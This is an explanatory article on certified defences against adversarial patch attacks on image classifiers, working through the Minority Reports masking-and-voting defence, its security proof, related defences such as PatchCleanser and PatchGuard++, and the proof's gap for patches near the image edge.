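# Certified security against patch attacks on image classifiers: bounding the worst case over every patch placement and content

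## What can a patch attacker do, and why is testing with attacks not enough?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks. A network computes a confidence score for every class on its list and returns the class with the highest score. Training uses calculus to adjust the network's parameters, step by step, to raise the score of the right class on a large set of example images. An attacker can leave the parameters alone and use the same calculus to compute how each pixel should change to raise the score of a wrong class, then change the pixels accordingly.

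In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker changes only the pixels inside one small region of the image, but can set them to any values. Much of the research on attacks instead lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. That is hard to do to a physical object, whereas anybody can put a sticker on a road sign. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of the adversarial patch to 2017, when Tom Brown and colleagues trained a patch that made classifiers return a label the attacker chose.

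Defenders first used filters meant to find or blur the patch, and from 2020 they used certificates. A certificate is a proof that no attack allowed to a stated attacker can succeed on a given image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) presented the first certified defence against patches. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) described a method that classifies many copies of an image, each with a different region covered. For some of the images in three standard datasets, the paper proved that no patch of up to 5×5 pixels could cause a wrong answer without raising an alarm, which means that the defence refuses to classify an image it judges to be attacked.

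### The attacker

The attacker that McCoyd and colleagues assume has complete knowledge of the model, chooses one square of limited size anywhere in the digital image, and sets every pixel in that square to any value in the pixel range. In symbols, let x be the original image, let P be a grid with ones inside the chosen square and zeros elsewhere, and let δ hold the attacker's pixel values. The patched image is then

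x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ δ

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the square nothing changes. Inside it, nothing of the original need survive. Chiang and colleagues work with the same attacker, and so do Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, a defence from October 2026, so certificates from either end of that period concern the same kind of opponent, even though the images and the patches have grown.

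Full knowledge is the assumption that people most often want to drop, since few real attackers have a copy of the network. It means that the attacker knows the defence as well as the classifier, including any step that cleans up the image beforehand. Two results from 2026 show how misleading a test can be without this assumption. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, took ready-made patches that had been optimised against three older networks and pasted them onto photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. The accuracy of ResNet-18, one of the three, fell from 76.1% to 29.8%. ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a "vision transformer", fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%, which on its own might suggest that the model is nearly safe. Zhou and colleagues instead ran an attack on a vision transformer of their own, using 500 ImageNet images of 224×224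 pixels. Its accuracy was 14.6% under a 16×16 patch and 0.0% under a 32×32 patch, which fills 2% of the image. The two experiments used different transformers and patches, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of more than eighty points leaves little doubt that borrowed patches are a poor test.

The freedom to choose the placement, meaning the position of the patch's top-left pixel, matters nearly as much. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) slid fixed patches over ImageNet photographs in two-pixel steps and recorded how a standard ResNet-50 network classified each result. One 50×50-pixel patch fooled the network on 39% of images when placed at random, but on 84% of images at least one placement worked. When the patch was shrunk to 10×10 pixels, 0.2% of the image, at least one placement still worked on 69% of images. The full attacker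 may also redesign the patch for each image, which this study did not do.

Working in the digital image also favours the attacker, who can write pixel values straight into it without losing any of the pattern to printing or photography. A physical patch has to go through both. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the printer loses detail, and how lighting, distance, viewing angle and camera quality then degrade the pattern further.

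Requiring the patch to be square only mildly restricts the attacker, who can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. As Chiang and colleagues point out, a guarantee for a 5×5 square therefore also covers every smaller shape that fits inside one. The attacker is still limited to one patch of a maximum size and cannot change anything outside it.

### The images, and the size of the search

McCoyd and colleagues used three datasets of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST contains images of clothing in the same format. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles. A 5×5 patch covers 25 pixels, about 3.2% of an MNIST image and 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

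An n×n patch has (m − n + 1)² possible placements on an m×m image, because its top-left pixel can sit in m − n + 1 rows and as many columns. A 5×5 patch therefore has 24² = 576 placements on a 28×28 image and 28² = 784 on a 32×32 one. A computer can try all of these, but it can't try all the possible contents. With the usual 256 brightness levels, 25 grey pixels allow 256²⁵ different patches, a number with 61 digits. In colour, each pixel has three values, so there are 256⁷⁵ patches, a number with 181 digits. Even at a single placement, testing can therefore cover only some of the possible patches, and it can miss one that fools the classifier.

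### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the defended classifier labels correctly without raising an alarm. A defence can easily lower it, which affects users even when there is no attack.

What one would like to know in addition is the share of images that stay safe against the worst patch the rules allow. Write A(x, p, l) for the image x with contents p placed at l, and let s equal 1 if the classifier handles the result correctly and 0 if it does not. Then, following the formula that Chiang and colleagues use, the true robust accuracy over N images is

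(1/N) · Σ min s(A(x, p, l))

where the sum runs over the images and the minimum runs over every allowed placement l and every allowed content p. Because s is either 0 or 1, an image contributes 1 only if every patch at every placement fails. A single successful patch brings its contribution down to 0.

If a defence can raise alarms, an alarm on a patched image counts as correct. McCoyd and colleagues also require the defence to label the unmodified image correctly and without an alarm, because otherwise a defence that raised an alarm on every image would score perfectly.

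Nobody can compute that minimum directly for an ordinary network. There are too many possible patch contents to try them all, and the network's score varies so irregularly with the pixels that a method which climbs towards higher scores may stop at a local maximum below the highest one. Researchers can instead bound the true figure from above and below.

An attack tries only some of the allowed patches, so it may miss the worst one. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under the particular attacks tried, is therefore an upper bound on the share that would be classified correctly under every allowed patch. If an attack fails on an image, either the image is safe or the search was too weak, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

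A certificate gives the approach from below. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence handles correctly when they are unmodified and that also carry a certificate. For each of them the minimum is known to be 1. The remaining images may be safe or unsafe. They count as 0 because nobody has proved anything about them. On any one set of images, then,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

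Chiang and colleagues report lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for networks they trained to be certifiable by interval arithmetic. Against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, certificates covered 24.9% of images, and 29.1% withstood a gradient attack. The true figure should lie between the two, give or take some sampling error, since the attack ran on only 400 images. For an ordinary network with no certificate, the lower bound is zero, and any estimate of robustness depends entirely on the quality of the attack.

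Low accuracy under attack proves that a model is vulnerable, because each successful patch is a demonstrated failure. But high accuracy may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

### How undefended models fared in 2020

Attacks on undefended models at the time mostly gave conclusive results. To learn how large a patch an attacker needs, McCoyd and colleagues attacked 100 MNIST images and 300 Fashion MNIST images at every patch placement, using projected gradient descent. This method computes how the score of the desired wrong class responds to each pixel in the square, moves the pixels a step in the direction that raises that score, clips them to the permitted range, and repeats. They allowed up to 150 steps per placement and counted an image as lost if the attack succeeded at any placement.

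On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 19% of images with a 4×4 patch, 45% with 6×6 and 80% with 8×8. On Fashion MNIST, it succeeded on 27% with 4×4, 50% with 5×5 and 60% with 6×6. The MNIST rates come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is up to ten percentage points. When a 6×6 patch worked on an MNIST digit, it worked at an average of 41 of the 529 possible placements (under 8%), so a test at one fixed position would have missed most of these weaknesses.

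Chiang and colleagues also let the patch go anywhere, but found that it did much more damage. A 5×5 patch cut the accuracy of undefended models from 98.5% to 3.3% on MNIST and from 66.5% to 0.4% on CIFAR-10. These figures are averages over three models, tested on 400 images from each dataset. Even a 2×2 patch cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 66.3% to 25.4%.

These figures don't show that the networks of McCoyd and colleagues were far sturdier, because their attack had a harder task. For each image, they picked a random target from among the classes the network considered least likely, and counted only patches that produced that label. A patch that turned a 4 into a 9 was a failure if the target was 0. Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse, so when the targeted success rate is 45%, the untargeted rate could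 be far higher. The two experiments also used different networks. The untargeted experiment is closer to what a certificate addresses, because a certificate has to rule out every wrong label.

Later networks are still vulnerable to patches. Zhou and colleagues also tested an undefended transformer on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224. Its accuracy was 67.2% under a 16×16 patch and 0.8% under a 32×32 patch, which would be about four and a half pixels wide at the images' original scale.

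### Two defences that failed against an informed attacker

An obvious way to protect such weak models is to find the patch and remove it. Two defences from before 2020 used rules of thumb to do this, and both had encouraging test results.

Pixel values tend to jump sharply from one pixel to the next inside an adversarial patch. Local gradient smoothing, by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, therefore measures how abruptly the image changes around each pixel and darkens the pixel in proportion, so busy regions fade and smooth ones stay as they are. The classifier's error is also often unusually sensitive to the pixels in and around a patch. Digital watermarking, by Jamie Hayes, computes that sensitivity for every pixel, looks for a dense cluster of high values and masks it out. Hayes reported 63% accuracy under 42×42 patches on ImageNet, and a drop of 12 percentage points in accuracy on clean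 images.

Chiang and colleagues first attacked both defences with a standard gradient method that ignored the cleaning step, and largely reproduced the good results. Under 42×42 patches on ImageNet, accuracy was 78% with smoothing and 56% with watermarking. They then designed attacks that accounted for the cleaning step. For smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing operation, so that the search favoured patches that would still work after being smoothed. Watermarking contains a step with no usable gradient, so they ran the defence normally in the forward direction but computed gradients as if that step left the image unchanged. This approximation is crude but good enough to guide the search. Accuracy with 42×42 patches fell to 14% for smoothing and 13% for watermarking. With 60×60 patches, it was 3% and 5%.

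These ImageNet experiments, like the original evaluations, allowed patches only in the corners of the image. The attacker described above can put them anywhere, so even 14% and 13% are upper bounds, and probably loose ones.

On CIFAR-10, watermarking appeared to keep 59.3% accuracy under a naive 5×5 attack, although its accuracy on clean images was 45.3%. Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes some region, which tends to be the patch in a patched image but is a piece of the object in a clean one. An attacker can leave the image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The 14-point gap therefore showed, even before anyone adapted the attack, that the naive attack was far from the worst case. The informed attack reduced accuracy to 15.6%.

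A heuristic defence that stops most known attacks can still fail against a new one. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, ran five attacks against six heuristic defences on ImageNet, with 84×84 patches covering 14% of the image and "toaster" as the target label. They made every patched image using the undefended network, without tuning it to the defence. Digital watermarking let through 1.4% of the attacks in the style of Brown and colleagues and 89.8% of those made by a new method that keeps the patch inconspicuous. SAC, a more recent defence that trains a second network to find the patch and cut it out, let through at most 11.6% under any of the four older attacks and 100% under the new one. Testing SAC with only the older attacks would have given good reason to trust it.

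*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which concerns the related task of locating objects, found that a heuristic defence called PAD held up fairly well against an attack designed with it in mind, while SAC was easy to bypass. PAD may be robust, or the attack that defeats it may not have been devised yet, and more testing with attacks cannot settle which.

Chiang and colleagues turned to certificates for this reason. They write that with a guarantee, one need not worry about an attacker with a stronger optimiser or a better way of choosing the placement. The guarantee must hold for all 784 placements of a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image and for every possible content at each placement. A computer can check the placements one by one, but covering every content requires an argument that holds whatever the patch shows.

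## How does masking the image produce predictions the attacker cannot touch?

If a defender knew where the patch was, they could cover it with a grey square and pass the result to a classifier trained to handle images with a missing region. The classifier's prediction would then depend only on pixels the attacker had not changed. The Minority Reports defence of McCoyd and colleagues starts from this easy case.

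Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, put the observation into symbols. A mask is a region that the defender overwrites with a fixed value before classification. Let M be a grid with ones under the mask and zeros elsewhere, so that (1 − M) ⊙ x is the image x with the masked pixels blanked out. If the patched image x′ differs from x only inside a patch that the mask covers, then

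(1 − M) ⊙ x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x

The clean and attacked images differ only in the area under the mask, so blanking that area makes them identical. The network gives the same output for the same input, so its prediction on the masked attack image is the one it would have made on the masked clean image. This is an unaffected prediction. Full knowledge of the network doesn't help the attacker, because no trace of the patch reaches the network. An unaffected prediction can still be wrong, since the mask may hide the part of the picture needed to classify it.

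The equation holds because the fill does not depend on the pixels it covers. McCoyd and colleagues mention that a defender could replace the grey with inpainting, in which a program fills the masked area with plausible content. That would be equally safe as long as the program used only the visible pixels.

The defender does not know where the patch is. Digital watermarking estimates its location, but an attacker who knows the defense can make that estimate wrong. Minority Reports instead masks every part of the image in turn, so the mask covers the patch in at least one copy.

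### Moving the mask across the image

McCoyd and colleagues defend against patches of up to 5×5 pixels by moving a 7×7 mask across the image one pixel at a time. On a 28×28 image from MNIST or Fashion MNIST, the mask has 28 − 7 + 1 = 22 possible positions along each axis, so an ordinary classifier, which they call the inner model, classifies 22 × 22 = 484 masked copies of each image. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image requires 26 × 26 = 676 copies.

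For each copy, the inner model returns a confidence score for each of the ten classes. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The defence arranges them by mask position in a prediction grid, which is 22×22 for the smaller images and 26×26 for CIFAR-10. The entry p(i, j, c) is the confidence in class c when the mask's top-left pixel is in row i and column j.

A 5×5 mask would hide each possible 5×5 patch at only one position. The 7×7 mask is two pixels wider, so several positions hide the same patch. If the patch occupies rows a to a + 4 and the mask occupies rows i to i + 6, the mask covers the patch vertically when i ≤ a and i + 6 ≥ a + 4, so i can be a − 2, a − 1 or a. The same holds for columns, so nine mask positions hide the patch completely, and they form a 3×3 block in the prediction grid. In general, a mask d pixels wider than the patch hides it at (d + 1)² positions.

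Fewer mask positions cover a patch near the border, because the mask cannot extend past the edge of the image. Only one covers a patch in the corner. The full block of nine mask positions covers 400 of the 576 patch placements on a 28×28 image, and 576 of the 784 on a 32×32 image. McCoyd and colleagues write as if every placement had all nine, an error that matters for the security proof.

Even for a patch in the middle, the attacker may be able to influence all but nine of the 484 predictions. The defence gets its name from the remaining minority, less than 2%, which still reports what the image showed before the attack.

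The wider mask also hides more of the object that the inner model has to recognise. It covers 49 pixels (about 6% of an MNIST image or 5% of a CIFAR-10 image) instead of 25.

### From predictions to votes

The defence doesn't know which nine predictions are the unaffected ones, so it examines every 3×3 block of the prediction grid. In the simplest version, a block votes for a class only if all nine of its predictions agree. The votes form a voting grid v, defined as

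v(i, j) = c, if c is the class with the highest confidence in all nine cells p(i + s, j + t), where s and t each run over 0, 1 and 2;

v(i, j) = abstention, otherwise.

A 3×3 block can take 20 vertical and 20 horizontal positions in a 22×22 grid, so the voting grid is 20×20. For CIFAR-10 it is 24×24.

If the voting grid contains only one class, with or without abstentions, the defence returns that class. If it contains two or more classes, the defence raises an alarm. The published rule doesn't cover a grid containing only abstentions.

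If the patch lies away from the border, the nine unaffected predictions fill exactly one block and so determine exactly one entry of the voting grid. When the inner model gets all nine right, this entry votes for the true class. If the patch then makes any other block vote for a wrong class, the grid contains two classes and the defence raises an alarm. If no block votes for a wrong class, the true class is the only one left and the defence returns it. The attack fails in both cases, but this guarantee depends on the nine predictions being correct, which the security proof has to check for each image.

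Requiring nine predictions to agree also reduces false alarms on clean images. An inner model that classifies 484 masked versions of a digit will probably misread a few of them, for instance when the mask hides the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. If one deviating prediction were enough to raise an alarm, the defence would reject many clean images. Under the unanimity rule, a false alarm occurs only if the model makes the same mistake at nine neighbouring mask positions.

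### Three MNIST digits

McCoyd and colleagues illustrate the rule with prediction grids for individual digits. In the grid for a clean 7, nearly all cells predict 7, with a few scattered errors. A stray error in the interior belongs to nine overlapping blocks and can make all nine abstain, but it cannot produce a vote for the wrong class by itself. The voting grid therefore contains only 7s and abstentions, and the defence returns 7. According to the paper, clean images typically produce either this pattern or complete agreement.

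In another example, an attacker has placed a patch near the centre of a 1 to make the classifier see a 2. The inner model predicts 2 wherever the mask leaves the patch exposed. It predicts 1 at the nine mask positions that cover the patch completely, and at some positions in a ring around them, where the mask hides enough of the patch to spoil its effect. The voting grid contains both 1s and 2s, so the defence raises an alarm. Some attacks produce an even messier grid, including one with unanimous blocks for 3, 2 and 6.

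The third image is clean but looks attacked. Most of its cells predict 3, while a cluster towards the upper left predicts 5. A defender would see the same pattern if the digit were really a 5 and a patch in that corner had turned most of the predictions into 3s. Here, the 5s are ordinary errors that happen to lie side by side. The unanimity rule treats both cases the same, so it raises a false alarm.

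### Averaged confidence and the threshold τ

The unanimity rule ignores how confident the inner model is. A block of nine hesitant predictions counts as much as a block of nine firm ones, and one bad cell can silence eight good ones. The full version of the defence addresses both problems. For each block and each class, it takes the nine confidence scores, drops the lowest, and averages the other eight. The block votes for a class if this average reaches a threshold τ:

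v(i, j) = c, if the average of the eight highest of the nine scores p(i + s, j + t, c) is at least τ;

v(i, j) = abstention, if no class reaches τ.

The full version tolerates a single outlier better than the unanimity rule does, but it is stricter about general uncertainty. Suppose τ = 0.9 and eight cells in a block give the true class a confidence of 0.97, while the ninth gives it 0.10. Under the unanimity rule the block would abstain, because the ninth cell favours another class. A plain average of all nine scores would be 0.87, which is also too low. The full version drops the lowest score, so the average is 0.97 and the block votes. If all nine cells instead favoured the same class with a confidence of 0.60, the block would vote under the unanimity rule but abstain in the full version, because 0.60 is below τ.

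The formula could allow one block to vote for two classes. Any two classes' scores in a cell add up to at most 1, so their scores over nine cells add up to at most 9. For both classes to reach τ, each would need a total of at least 8τ, or 16τ together. This is impossible if τ is above 9/16 (about 0.56), so at a threshold like 0.9 each block has at most one vote.

At τ = 0.9, the defence no longer raises a false alarm on the ambiguous 3. The inner model's confidence in its cluster of 5s is too low for any block there to reach the threshold, so those blocks abstain and only votes for 3 remain. But an attack might go unnoticed if the masks in that region hid the patch, because there would be no confident vote for 3 to contradict whatever the attacker produced elsewhere.

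Raising τ thus creates more abstentions, which reduces false alarms on clean images but leaves more places where an attack could escape detection. The Berkeley dissertation *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, which includes the same defence, reports a CIFAR-10 setting with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and clean accuracy only 0.1 points below that of the inner model alone, but this setting certified fewer than half of the images.

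*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes a related detector with a similar threshold but no blocks. It masks the network's internal features instead of the pixels, and raises an alarm if any masked prediction contradicts the unmasked one with a confidence above τ. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.3% and raised certified accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. The trade-off is in the same direction as in Minority Reports, but here the defender lost little clean accuracy for a sizeable gain in certified accuracy.

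### Training the inner model on masked images

The scheme depends on an inner model that recognises objects with a piece missing. McCoyd and colleagues adapted existing convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image to detect local patterns. For CIFAR-10, they used a 600,000-parameter version of SimpNet. *Towards Principled Design of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), by Seyyed Hossein HasanPour and colleagues, had introduced SimpNet as a simple architecture that could match much larger ones. For Fashion MNIST, they used VGG-16, a 16-layer network, and for MNIST, a small network that Chris Deotte had published on the data science site Kaggle.

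*Minority Reports* masks a randomly placed square in a training image each time the image is used. This resembles cutout, which Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor proposed in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017). Cutout also blanks out a random square, but its purpose is to make networks better at classifying complete images. DeVries and Taylor found that the network should sometimes see most of the picture, so they either let the square extend past the edge or masked only half of the images. The inner model of *Minority Reports* has less need for complete images, because the defence only gives it masked ones.

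McCoyd and colleagues made two further changes. Along with the image, the inner model receives a second grid of the same height and width, with 0 for every hidden pixel and 1 for every visible one. Without it, the network would have to work out for itself whether a grey square was a mask or a grey object. They also replaced the ordinary convolutions with a kind that Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Sparsity Invariant CNNs*, had developed for laser scans, in which most of the pixels have no measurement. An ordinary filter multiplies each pixel x in its window by a weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The modified filter uses only the visible pixels and divides by their number:

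output = Σ(o · x · w) / (Σo + ε) + b

where o is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, the sums run over the filter's window, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A filter that sees three of its nine pixels therefore gives an output on a similar scale to one that sees all nine.

Each layer also passes on an updated grid of visible positions, in which a position counts as visible if the filter's window contained at least one visible pixel. With 3×3 filters moving one pixel at a time, a 7×7 hole shrinks to 5×5 after the first layer, then to 3×3, then to a single position, and disappears after the fourth layer. Later layers work with a complete grid in which information from the surroundings has filled the hole.

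Uhrig and colleagues found that their convolutions worked better than filling in missing pixels with a default value or just supplying the grid of visible pixels as an extra input. But their missing pixels were scattered across the image, whereas a mask leaves one solid hole. McCoyd and colleagues did not test how much the special convolutions contributed to their defence, and later masking defences have done well with standard networks.

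To test whether masked training made the inner models worse at ordinary images, they trained each architecture four times with masks and four times without, then measured accuracy on unmasked images. On CIFAR-10 it was 92.5% either way. With masked training, it fell from 94.1% to 93.8% on Fashion MNIST and rose from 99.58% to 99.63% on MNIST. The largest change, 0.3 points, is no bigger than the variation between training runs. Accuracy was slightly lower on masked images, which are the only ones the inner model receives in use.

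McCoyd and colleagues report that their defence became "extremely ineffective" without masked training, but they give no figure. *PatchCleanser* (2021), by Chong Xiang and colleagues, gives figures for a different masking defence, which certifies an image only if the classifier stays correct under every pair of masks from a fixed set. With a ResNet network on CIFAR-10, it certified 39.4% of images after normal training and 78.8% after training with random masks. On photographs of house numbers, certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3%, while clean accuracy was almost the same, at 96.6% and 96.9%. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have missed this difference. The effect was much smaller for a vision transformer on ImageNet, where certified accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.1%.

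Normal training can fail badly on traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs and measured how often a normally trained network misclassified them with a single mask in each position. Masks at the border caused about 3% errors, but the four masks over the centre caused 50–59%, because they hid the digits or symbol that tell one sign from another. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate. Training a larger network, a ResNet-50, on masked signs, with extra weight on masks over the centre, raised its certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%.

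The defence also slightly lowered the normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy under patches optimised against the undefended network, from 76.6% of signs to 74.6%, since the masks caused more errors than they prevented. After masked training, the defence raised accuracy under such patches from 80.7% to 85.7%. This time, though, the training noticeably reduced the defended network's accuracy on clean signs, from 96.1% to 93.7%. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, and two masks hide more than the single one in Minority Reports, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

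## How does the worst-case analysis prove that no patch succeeds unnoticed?

To certify a clean image, the defender runs the defence on it and works out from the resulting voting grid alone what the defence would do if anyone added a patch of up to 5×5 pixels. McCoyd and colleagues run no attacks for this, and they don't need to know how the inner model responds to any particular patch.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define what such a proof has to establish. Let A(x) be the set of all images that the attacker can make from the image x, and let g(x) be the label that the defence gives to x. The defence has certified detection for x if

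for every x′ in A(x): if g(x′) ≠ g(x), the defence raises an alarm on x′.

The proof rules out only a patch that changes the label without raising an alarm. An attacker may still be able to replace a label with an alarm, and somebody then has to discard the image or pass it to a fallback system. A stronger guarantee, certified recovery, would rule out the alarm as well.

### The argument

Suppose every entry in the clean image's voting grid votes for the same class c, with no abstentions. McCoyd and colleagues argue that the defence will then return c or raise an alarm for every patched version of the image. Their proof has four steps.

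1. If a mask covers the whole patch, the inner model's prediction is unaffected, so it is the same as for the clean image.
2. If a mask leaves any part of the patch visible, assume that the attacker can give that copy any confidence scores at all.
3. Wherever the patch lies, nine neighbouring masks cover it completely. Their predictions form a 3×3 block, so the patch cannot change that block's entry in the voting grid.
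4. The unchanged entry still votes for c. If all the other entries vote for c or abstain, the defence returns c. If any of them votes for another class, the grid contains two classes and the defence raises an alarm.

The defence can return a wrong class without an alarm only if no entry in the grid votes for c. The unchanged entry votes for c, so this cannot happen. The same vote rules out a grid made up entirely of abstentions, a case the published voting rule does not address. The argument applies to any wrong class the attacker chooses.

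On a 28×28 image, the second step assumes that the attacker can set 475 of the 484 predictions at will, which is far more power than a real attacker has. A real attacker has to choose one set of 25 pixel values, which then appears in all 475 masked copies of the image. Where the mask stops one row short of covering the patch, only five of those pixels are visible. McCoyd and colleagues call their assumption "very conservative", but it lets them avoid testing every possible patch, which would be impossible. None of the 256²⁵ possible grey patches can change the nine predictions made with the patch fully covered, and the proof already allows for any change to the rest.

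Certification also takes hardly any extra computation. The defence already needs the 484 predictions to classify the image, so it only has to check that all the votes agree.

Xiang and Mittal use the same argument in PatchGuard++, but with single predictions instead of blocks. Their certification procedure checks the prediction under each mask and rejects the image if any prediction is wrong or has a confidence below τ. An image that passes therefore has a correct and confident prediction for every mask, including whichever one would cover the patch. On a patched version of the image, the prediction under that mask is still correct. If the attacker has changed the prediction for the unmasked image, the two disagree and the defence raises an alarm.

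### A patch at row 10, column 12

In a 28×28 image with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 27, a 5×5 patch with its top-left pixel at row 10, column 12, or (10, 12), fills rows 10 to 14 and columns 12 to 16. A 7×7 mask covers the patch completely if it starts in row 8, 9 or 10 and column 10, 11 or 12. The predictions from these nine masks form the block that starts at (8, 10), so the patch cannot change voting entry (8, 10).

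The patch may change any of the other entries. Entry (8, 11), for instance, uses columns 11 to 13 of the prediction grid, and a mask that starts in column 13 leaves the patch's first column visible. Of these other entries, 24 share at least one prediction with the untouched block, and the remaining 375 share none.

A patch at (a, b) leaves entry (a − 2, b − 2) untouched, so each entry of the voting grid corresponds to one patch placement. A vote for the true class at (8, 10) proves that no patch at (10, 12) can produce a wrong label without an alarm, whatever the other entries contain. An abstention at (8, 10) leaves open the possibility that a patch at (10, 12) could do so. A full certificate requires a vote for the true class at every entry because the attacker can choose any placement.

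### What one abstention costs

Suppose the image shows a 7 and the threshold τ is 0.9. The inner model gives 7 a confidence of 0.97 at every mask position except (8, 10) and (10, 12), where it gives only 0.30. The block that starts at (8, 10) is the only one that contains both weak predictions. The voting rule drops one of them, but the other pulls the average down to

(7 × 0.97 + 0.30) / 8 ≈ 0.886

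so the entry abstains. Every other block contains at most one weak prediction, drops it, and votes for 7. With 399 votes for 7 and one abstention, the defence correctly returns 7.

An attacker with total control over the uncovered predictions would put the patch at (10, 12) and turn all 475 of them into a 1 with full confidence. The 375 entries whose blocks don't overlap the untouched block would vote for 1. Each of the 24 overlapping blocks contains at most six of the original predictions, so its average for 7 is at most 6/8 = 0.75, and its entry would vote for 1 or abstain. The untouched entry would still abstain. With no vote for 7 in the grid, the defence would return 1 without an alarm.

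If the untouched block abstains, the attacker can stop every overlapping block from voting for 7 and revealing the attack, even at a lower threshold. The attacker can set the score for 7 to zero in every uncovered copy, so an overlapping block could reach τ only through the predictions it shares with the untouched block. If those were enough, the untouched block would also have reached τ and would not have abstained. An attacker with total control can therefore succeed unnoticed at any placement whose entry abstains, and the test is exact for this imaginary attacker.

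A real attacker could easily fail on the same image. Entry (7, 10), just above the abstention, votes for 7 on the clean image. To stop it, the attacker has to lower the confidence in 7 in three copies where only the bottom row of the patch is visible, for example from 0.97 to 0.78 in all three, or to 0.40 in one of them. The attacker has to do the same for the entry below with only the top row visible, for the entry to the left with only the right column, and for the entry to the right with only the left column. The attacker has to do all this with the same 25 pixels, while also removing the votes for 7 everywhere else and producing at least one vote for a wrong class. If even one vote for 7 remains, the defence returns 7 or raises an alarm, even though the image has no certificate.

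A full grid of votes is thus sufficient for safety, but not necessary. McCoyd and colleagues suspect that many of the images they cannot certify are secure. The ambiguous handwritten 3 described earlier may be one of them. At τ = 0.9 the defence labels it correctly, but a cluster of abstentions prevents certification. McCoyd and colleagues write that a sticker under the non-voting areas "would be undetected", but their analysis leaves open whether any such sticker exists.

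A grid with an abstention can still certify an image against smaller patches. A 4×4 patch at (10, 12) leaves sixteen predictions untouched, and these contain four complete blocks, which determine entries (7, 9), (7, 10), (8, 9) and (8, 10). In the example, the last of these abstains but the other three vote for 7, and one vote is enough. The image is therefore certified against a 4×4 patch at this placement, though not against a 5×5 patch.

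### The voting rule

Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, a related defence for vision transformers, note that Minority Reports misses some attacks because it drops the lowest score in each block. When the attacker can't affect any of the nine predictions in a block, this can happen only if the image has no certificate. Minority Reports computes the block's entry from those nine predictions by a fixed rule, so the patch can't change the entry, whether the rule drops one score or none.

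The rule does have to give each block at most one vote. As the previous section showed, two classes cannot both reach τ if it is above 9/16. That limit is exact. Suppose one cell gives class A a confidence of 1 and class B a confidence of 0, another cell gives the reverse, and the other seven give each class 0.5. Each class drops the cell in which it scored 0, and both end up with an average of

(1 + 7 × 0.5) / 8 = 9/16

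If the rule averaged all nine scores, the limit would be 1/2. It is higher because the two classes can drop different cells.

At a threshold of 9/16 or below, the defender needs a way to choose between two qualifying classes, such as taking the one with the higher average. The proof still works as long as the choice depends only on the nine predictions in the block.

### Certified safe and certified accurate

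The proof does not require c to be the correct class. If the inner model confidently classifies a badly written 4 as a 9 at every mask position, the voting grid contains only 9s, so any patched version will produce a 9 or an alarm. McCoyd and colleagues call such an image certified safe. They call it certified accurate only if the class is also correct, and only certified accurate images count towards certified accuracy. A certified safe image cannot cause a false alarm when it has not been attacked, because its voting grid contains only one class.

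In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues likewise define certified detection by comparing the patched image's label with the clean image's label, which may itself be wrong. Checking accuracy requires the true label, so *PatchCleanser* certifies only labelled images.

### Patches near the edge of the image

The third step of the proof fails near the edge of the image. If every mask must lie wholly inside the image, fewer than nine masks cover some patches, and only one covers a patch in the corner. Huang and colleagues also count only such masks when they describe Minority Reports.

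The table shows how many patch placements are covered by each number of masks. The last column gives the highest average score that the true class is guaranteed to keep in any block if the attacker sets that class's score to zero in every uncovered copy.

| Masks covering the whole patch | Placements on a 28×28 image | Placements on a 32×32 image | Highest guaranteed average for the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
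| 9 | 400 | 576 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 80 | 96 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 80 | 96 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.13 |

The proof therefore holds for 69% of the placements on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and for 73% on CIFAR-10. In the remaining placements, the patch is less than two pixels from at least one edge.

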